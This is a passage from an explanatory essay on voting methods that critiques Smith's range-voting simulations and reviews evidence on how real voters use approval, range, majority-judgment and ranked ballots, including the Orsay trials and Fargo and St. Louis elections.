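
The results in the honest column largely follow from how Smith defines success. If honest voters reported their utilities unchanged, range voting would always elect the candidate with the highest total utility, and its regret would be zero. The 0.05 in the table arises only because Smith's honest voters stretch their scores to fill the scale. Smith objects to judging methods by how often they elect the Condorcet winner because Condorcet methods are guaranteed to come out best on that measure, but his own measure gives honest range voting almost the same advantage.

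Total utility is still a reasonable measure for someone who accepts the case for adding up voters' utilities. But the simulations depend on that case, so they can't be used to persuade a critic who rejects it.

Strategic voters don't report their utilities, so the strategic column can't follow from the definition alone. It also depends heavily on Smith's assumption that voters believe two particular candidates are the frontrunners. He picks those two without regard to what the voters think of them. Under plurality and IRV, strategic voters put the frontrunner they prefer first, so one of the two always wins. The regret of 0.92 is the same as Smith found for a majority vote between two randomly chosen candidates. Range voters can also give the top score to anyone they like better than the midpoint between the frontrunners, so a better third candidate can still win.

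Voters never have to abandon their favourite under range and approval voting, which is a real advantage, but Smith's simulation exaggerates its value. Real frontrunners usually have a good deal of support, so limiting the contest to them does less harm than limiting it to two random candidates. Smith's strategic IRV voters also rank the other frontrunner last, although burying a candidate never helps under IRV.

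Comparing the methods within one column also assumes that voters are equally strategic under each. If range voters were strategic and IRV voters honest, both methods would have a regret of 0.32, and the Condorcet method with honest voters would have a lower regret, 0.22. But we can't assume that IRV voters would be honest in this setting, because IRV is often manipulable with five candidates and random preferences. In the American and Netflix data, honest IRV voters could rarely have gained by voting strategically.

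The tests on those data also measured the damage from strategy, under a more pessimistic assumption than Smith's. In each election, the group whose success would reduce total utility most voted strategically, and everyone else voted sincerely. On average, IRV and its close variants then lost at most 2 percent of the gap in total utility between the best and worst candidates, less than any other method. Range voting lost nothing with sincere voters, again by definition, but lost more than IRV when these groups voted strategically. This ranking differs from Smith's mainly because his strategic voters all follow the same unreliable poll, while here a single group takes whatever opportunity the method gives it.

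## How do real voters use rated ballots?

Simulations rely on assumptions about how voters behave. To find out what people do, researchers have run trial ballots that decide nothing, paid volunteers to vote in laboratories, and studied the few binding elections that use rated methods. Trials involve real voters and candidates, but participants gain nothing by voting strategically. Laboratory volunteers can gain from voting strategically, but researchers assign their preferences. In binding elections, voters have their own opinions and a stake in the result, but researchers can't tell from a secret ballot whether it matches the voter's honest opinion.

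### Grading twelve candidates in Orsay

In April 2007, after casting their official ballots in the French presidential election, voters at three polling stations in Orsay, a suburb of Paris, could fill in an unofficial second ballot. On it they could grade all twelve candidates on six levels, from Excellent to To Reject. *Election by Majority Judgment* (Balinski and Laraki, 2011) reports that 1,752 of the 2,360 people who voted officially took part, and 1,733 of them cast valid ballots.

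Only 52 percent of these voters gave anyone an Excellent, and a third gave their highest grade to two or more candidates. Someone trying to help a favourite as much as possible would have used the top grade, so almost half the voters weren't exaggerating upwards. It is harder to tell whether they exaggerated downwards. About 95 percent gave at least one candidate the lowest grade (To Reject, which included blanks), but with so many minor and extreme candidates, many of these low grades were probably honest.

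Balinski and Laraki say that participants had no incentive to grade strategically, but accept that some would have done so in a binding election. The trial is good evidence that people can grade twelve candidates without difficulty, but weak evidence about how they would grade if the result counted.

Balinski and Laraki also used the honest grades to estimate how many people voted strategically in the official election. If everyone had voted for the candidate they graded highest, the six smaller left-wing and green candidates would have received about 13.8 percent of the vote. They received 7.5 percent, and Balinski and Laraki infer that most of the difference went to the Socialist, Ségolène Royal. The estimate depends on how they divided the votes of people who gave their highest grade to more than one candidate.

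The centrist François Bayrou won under majority judgment, although he came third in the official vote in the same precincts, with 25.5 percent to Royal's 29.9 and Nicolas Sarkozy's 29.0. In one of the three precincts, however, majority judgment elected Royal, even though the grades suggest that Bayrou was the Condorcet winner and would have beaten her by 53.5 to 46.5 percent. Majority judgment can therefore fail to elect a Condorcet winner on real ballots.

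Balinski and Laraki also tested whether exaggeration could have made Royal the winner across all three precincts. About 33 percent of voters graded her above Bayrou, including 9 percent whose grades were already too far apart for any change to help her. If 38 percent of the rest of this group had exaggerated, Bayrou would still have won narrowly. Both candidates would have had a majority-grade of Good, with 42.2 percent of voters grading Bayrou higher than that and 42.0 percent grading Royal higher. Balinski and Laraki present this as a sign of resistance to exaggeration, but slightly more exaggeration would have changed the winner.

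Laraki reports that in the 2012 French poll, which also had no stakes, majority judgment raised Bayrou from fifth place to second and dropped Marine Le Pen from third to eighth.

### Trials of approval and range voting

Orsay hosted a large trial of approval voting during the 2002 French presidential election. Estimated approval was 36.7 percent for Jacques Chirac, 32.9 percent for Lionel Jospin and 25.1 percent for Jean-Marie Le Pen. On those figures, Jospin, not Le Pen, would have faced Chirac in a runoff.

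In later French trials of range voting, Baujard, Igersheim and their colleagues found that many voters left part of the scale unused, so those voters weren't exaggerating fully. But a voter who does use both ends may simply love one candidate and hate another, so researchers can't tell from the scores alone how many people exaggerated.

Researchers can better detect strategic voting by asking people separately for their honest opinions of the candidates. *Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2021) uses a survey taken before the 2016 American presidential election, in which respondents voted by plurality, approval voting, range voting and IRV. One group saw four candidates and the other saw nine. According to a summary in ProMarket, the researchers compared each method with an honest assessment of the candidates. This design is better at detecting strategy than a single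 trial ballot, although respondents still knew that their votes would not elect anyone.

People also approve many candidates when the vote isn't binding. The Center for Election Science's *The Early 2020 Democratic Primary* reports a poll in which respondents approved an average of 4.9 of 19 possible Democratic presidential candidates. Fewer than 9 percent approved only one. Voters in binding elections approve far fewer, though they also have far fewer candidates to choose from.

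### When voters are paid by result

In a laboratory, researchers can tell each volunteer how much money the volunteer will earn for each possible winner. The researchers then know which ballot would be honest and which would be strategically best.

Van der Straeten, Laslier, Sauger and Blais (2010), in *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, placed candidates and voters on a line and paid voters more when the winner was closer to them. Under plurality and approval voting, a model of fully strategic voters predicted most individual choices well. The model did poorly for two-round elections, where participants relied on simple rules of thumb. Under the single transferable vote (IRV when there is one winner), participants mostly voted sincerely. The researchers concluded that people vote strategically when the best strategy is easy to work out.

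That explanation fits approval voting, where voters who know the two leading candidates can easily find their best ballot with the leader rule.

People may adjust their strategy less well without clear information. *Heuristics and Voting Behavior in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* describes an experiment that varied how uncertain the result was across several election scenarios. In most scenarios, participants kept the same strategy as uncertainty increased, even when another would have served them better. Neither experiment tested range voting or majority judgment, so they don't show whether people with money at stake would exaggerate a score or grade.

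### Approval voting in Fargo and St. Louis

In 2018, Fargo, North Dakota, became the first American city to adopt approval voting, with more than 63 percent of voters in favour. St. Louis, Missouri, followed in November 2020, with 68.15 percent in favour according to Ballotpedia's *St. Louis, Missouri, Proposition D, Approval Voting Initiative (November 2020)*. Fargo used the method to elect officials directly, while St. Louis uses it in a March primary, from which the top two candidates advance to a general election in April.

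| Election | Candidates | Places to fill | Approvals per ballot | Leader's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fargo commission, 2020 | 7 | 2 seats | 1.8 | 44% |
| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 7 | 1 seat | 1.6 | 64.6% |
| Fargo commission, 2024 | 7 | 2 seats | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| St. Louis mayor, 2021 | 4 | 2 finalists | 1.6 | 57% |
| St. Louis mayor, 2025 | 4 | 2 finalists | 1.4 | 68.2% |
| St. Louis comptroller, 2025 | 3 | 2 finalists | 1.2 | 49.6% |

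The 2020 figures come from *Fargo’s First Approval Voting Election* (Raleigh 2020), the 2021 St. Louis figures from the Center for Election Science's *St. Louis voters use new approval voting system in March primary election*, and the rest from approval.vote, a website run by Felix Sargent. Sargent gives an average of 1.3 approvals per ballot across 38 races. That average understates voters' willingness to approve more than one candidate, because many races had only two candidates. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* counts 18 approval primaries in St. Louis in 2021, of which only eight had three or more candidates. In the others, both candidates were certain to advance however people voted.

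Supporters of approval voting in Fargo wanted to stop candidates from winning with small shares of a divided vote. MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026) reports that two commissioners won in 2016 with 15 and 16 percent. The winners in 2020, under approval voting, had 44 and 42 percent. Much of this increase probably comes from a change in what the percentages measure. Fargo voters could already vote for two commissioners under the old system, and the 2016 figures appear to be shares of all votes, not of voters. If people cast 1.6 votes each, as Raleigh reports for 2018, the 2016 winners had the support of about a quarter of voters. The average number of votes per person then rose only to 1.8 under approval voting.

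FairVote's *Ranked Choice Voting vs. Approval Voting* cites a poll on the 2022 race for mayor in which 60 percent of respondents had approved only one of the seven candidates. FairVote campaigns for IRV and treats this as a failure of approval voting. Some candidates encouraged voters to approve only one candidate. Tim Mahoney, the incumbent, expected every candidate to tell supporters to "just vote once because that has more power as a vote".

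Ballots with a single approval probably didn't decide that election. approval.vote's *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022) reports 64.6 percent approval for Mahoney and 32.1 percent for the runner-up, Arlette Preston. To catch him, Preston would have needed approvals from nearly half the voters who hadn't approved her. The 2024 contest for two commission seats was closer. approval.vote's *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024) reports 44.5 percent for the second winner and 38.9 percent for the third-place candidate, so extra approvals from a much smaller group could have changed the result.

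St. Louis has published full ballot records for its 2025 mayoral primary. approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025) reports that 67.2 percent of 34,945 voters approved one candidate, 26.1 percent approved two, and the rest approved three or four. Cara Spencer led with 23,826 approvals, and the incumbent, Tishaura Jones, was second with 11,612.

About 14,600 people approved only Spencer, more than the total who approved any other candidate. She would therefore also have finished first on a one-name ballot if those people had still voted for her. Jones's place in the final was less secure. Michael Butler came third, 2,911 approvals behind her. If about 13 percent of those who approved only one candidate, someone other than Butler, had approved him too, he would have reached the final instead of Jones.

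The primary for comptroller was much closer, with 49.6 percent approval for Donna Baringer and 48.0 percent for Darlene Green in approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* (2025). Electorama, a site that recounts elections under different methods, reports that Green would finish first on a one-name ballot and win under IRV, but those results depend on how the site turns approvals into votes and rankings. On the original ballots, more people must have approved Baringer but not Green than Green but not Baringer, because Baringer has more approvals in total. Both candidates advanced, and Baringer won in April.

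In 2021, three of the city's council runoffs reversed the order of the primary. In one ward, the primary leader had 69 percent approval and lost to a candidate with 46 percent. FairVote concludes that approval voting couldn't identify the candidate who would win head to head. The concern is fair, since approval ballots don't record which of two approved candidates a voter prefers. But turnout was 30 percent higher in the general election, and the campaign lasted another month, so some of the reversals may reflect different voters or changed opinions.

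FairVote also cites research by the political scientist David Kimball, who found that voters in majority-White wards of St. Louis were more likely to approve several candidates than those in majority-Black wards. FairVote infers that White voters probably had more say in choosing the finalists. The number of approvals alone doesn't show this, because a voter who approves a second candidate helps that candidate but gives up influence between the two.

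### Why approve only one candidate?

A ballot that approves only the voter's favourite is always sincere by the usual definition. The ballot alone doesn't show whether the voter likes nobody else, knows too little about the other candidates to support them, or left out a second candidate they like almost as much to help the favourite.

A poll by opponents of approval voting asked Fargo voters about their choices in 2020. Among those who had voted for a single candidate, 30 percent gave a strategic reason and 57 percent said the vote was their sincere opinion. People may not remember or admit their motives, but the poll suggests that most single approvals weren't tactical. Strategic voting is common under ordinary ballots too. In a French poll on the day of the first round of the 2007 presidential election, 10 percent of Le Pen's voters and 31 percent of Royal's said strategy had mainly determined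 their vote, the lowest and highest shares for any candidate.

In the St. Louis ballots, voters who approved Butler were much more likely to approve another candidate than voters who approved Spencer or Jones. Of the people who approved Spencer, 61.2 percent approved nobody else, compared with 58.0 percent for Jones and 15.6 percent for Butler. Of those who approved Butler, 60.6 percent also approved Spencer. We would expect this pattern from strategic voters, since supporters of the two leading candidates have little reason to approve anyone else, while supporters of a trailing candidate do have a reason. But sincere voters could also produce it, because many people who approved Butler may have liked Spencer best and found Butler acceptable.

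Voters in professional societies have behaved similarly. When the Mathematical Association of America elected its president in 1987, 79 percent of 3,924 voters approved just one of the five candidates. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, once the largest society to use approval voting, dropped it in 2002 because, according to its executive director, few members were using it. But most of its elections had only two candidates, so members had no good reason to approve more than one.

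Approval voting lets people support several candidates, but if two-thirds of them approve only one, the results will often resemble plurality results, which limits what advocates can promise. The option still matters in a close election, where the remaining third can easily decide who wins.

### North Dakota's ban

Representative Ben Koppelman sponsored a bill in 2023 to ban approval voting throughout North Dakota. The legislature passed it, but Governor Doug Burgum, a fellow Republican, vetoed it as an intrusion on local control. Koppelman's second attempt, North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025), prohibits both approval voting and ranked-choice voting and amends the home-rule powers of cities and counties. Governor Kelly Armstrong signed it on April 16, according to Reform Fargo, which had campaigned for approval voting. No jurisdiction in the state was using ranked-choice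 voting, as Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo’s unusual voting system* (2025) reports.

Koppelman argued that approval voting favours candidates who "pander to the middle" and hide their beliefs. This objection depends on what elections should reward, and many supporters of approval voting would count broad appeal as an advantage. Koppelman also argued that people in Fargo no longer had the same constitutional rights as other North Dakotans. This is less persuasive as an objection to the method itself, because everyone in Fargo had the same ballot and could still vote for only one candidate.

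On June 9, 2026, Fargo voters returned to choosing a single candidate, with five people running for mayor. Andrew Eggers, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told MPR News that such a crowded race could elect someone with little support. Josh Boschee then won with nearly 47 percent of the vote, and Michelle Turnberg came second with 27 percent, KFGO reported. The result became official later that month (Nelson, 2026, *June 9 City of Fargo election results are certified*).

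We can't recount that election under approval voting, because each ballot records a vote for only one candidate. But the other three candidates received about 26 percent of the vote between them. If Boschee's supporters had approved nobody else, Turnberg would have needed approvals from more than three-quarters of the other three candidates' voters to tie, even if none of them also approved Boschee. One of the three was a liberal, like Boschee, so approval voting seems unlikely to have changed the winner.

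St. Louis has kept approval voting. In November 2024, Missouri voters approved a constitutional amendment banning ranked-choice voting, but it exempted existing nonpartisan city elections like those in St. Louis, and the city used approval voting again in March 2025.

### Majority judgment and STAR in use

The largest real test of majority judgment was the *Primaire populaire* (People's Primary) of January 2022, in which about 400,000 people graded seven possible left-wing candidates for the French presidency. According to Laraki, the winner had a majority-grade of Very Good, two others had Good, three had Acceptable and one had Inadequate.

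If everyone had used only the highest and lowest grades, the majority-grades would also have been the highest or the lowest. So many would be very unlikely to fall in between if few people had used the middle of the scale. These grades are better evidence than an opinion poll, because the participants were choosing a winner. But they don't show how many people exaggerated, or whether supporters of one candidate did so more than others. Laraki, who co-invented the method, says it worked extremely well.

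The vote also had less force than an official primary because several leading politicians on the list had refused to be bound by it. Christiane Taubira won, then withdrew from the presidential race in March because she couldn't collect the 500 endorsements that French law requires. Participants who foresaw this may have used their grades to send a message as much as to choose a candidate.

Other organisations use majority judgment with fewer complications. Emmanuel Macron's party adopted it in 2020 and used it to choose 3,000 local representatives. The British Academy uses it to elect fellows, though neither vote is a public election.

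Voters have rejected STAR in the main votes on its adoption, narrowly in Lane County, Oregon, in 2018 and by nearly two to one in Eugene, the county's largest city, in 2024. The Independent Party of Oregon, though, switched from approval voting to STAR for its own nominations in 2020. Without ballots from regular public elections, it is hard to know whether voters would keep their scores distinct, as STAR's runoff encourages them to do.

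### Do IRV voters misreport less?

FairVote reports that 71 percent of voters in American IRV elections rank more than one candidate, while only 33 percent of St. Louis voters approved more than one in the 2025 primary for mayor. The gap makes sense because naming a second choice can't hurt a favourite under IRV. But the 71 percent figure doesn't show that the rankings are honest, since it would include any voters who put an acceptable candidate ahead of their real favourite.

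Ranking many candidates takes effort, too. In another French trial in 2007, in the northern town of Faches-Thumesnil, 960 people ranked the presidential candidates, and only 41 percent of the valid ballots ranked all twelve. Sarkozy won under IRV on these ballots, although Bayrou would have beaten him head to head by 52 to 48 percent.

*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) looks for opportunities for strategy in 110 American ranked-choice elections, 106 of them single-winner, by calculating the fewest extra ballots that would have let a losing candidate win. When the extra ballots were less than 20 percent of the vote, the most efficient plan was always to add first-place support for that candidate, never to help a weak rival avoid elimination. Completing the ballots that ran out of choices would probably have changed the outcome in only three of the 110 elections.

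These results suggest that elaborate schemes rarely offer an advantage over finding more supporters. They are weaker evidence about misreporting, such as when a group moves a compromise candidate above its favourite, because the study adds new ballots and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

The study also quotes research by Simmons and Waterbury, who found that ranked-choice voting seems to make people less certain how to choose and leaves some "neither sincere nor strategic". The laboratory volunteers may have voted sincerely under IRV because they couldn't work out a better ballot, which is a less flattering explanation for the shortage of strategic voting than IRV's supporters usually give. A campaign with good polling could work out that ballot for them.
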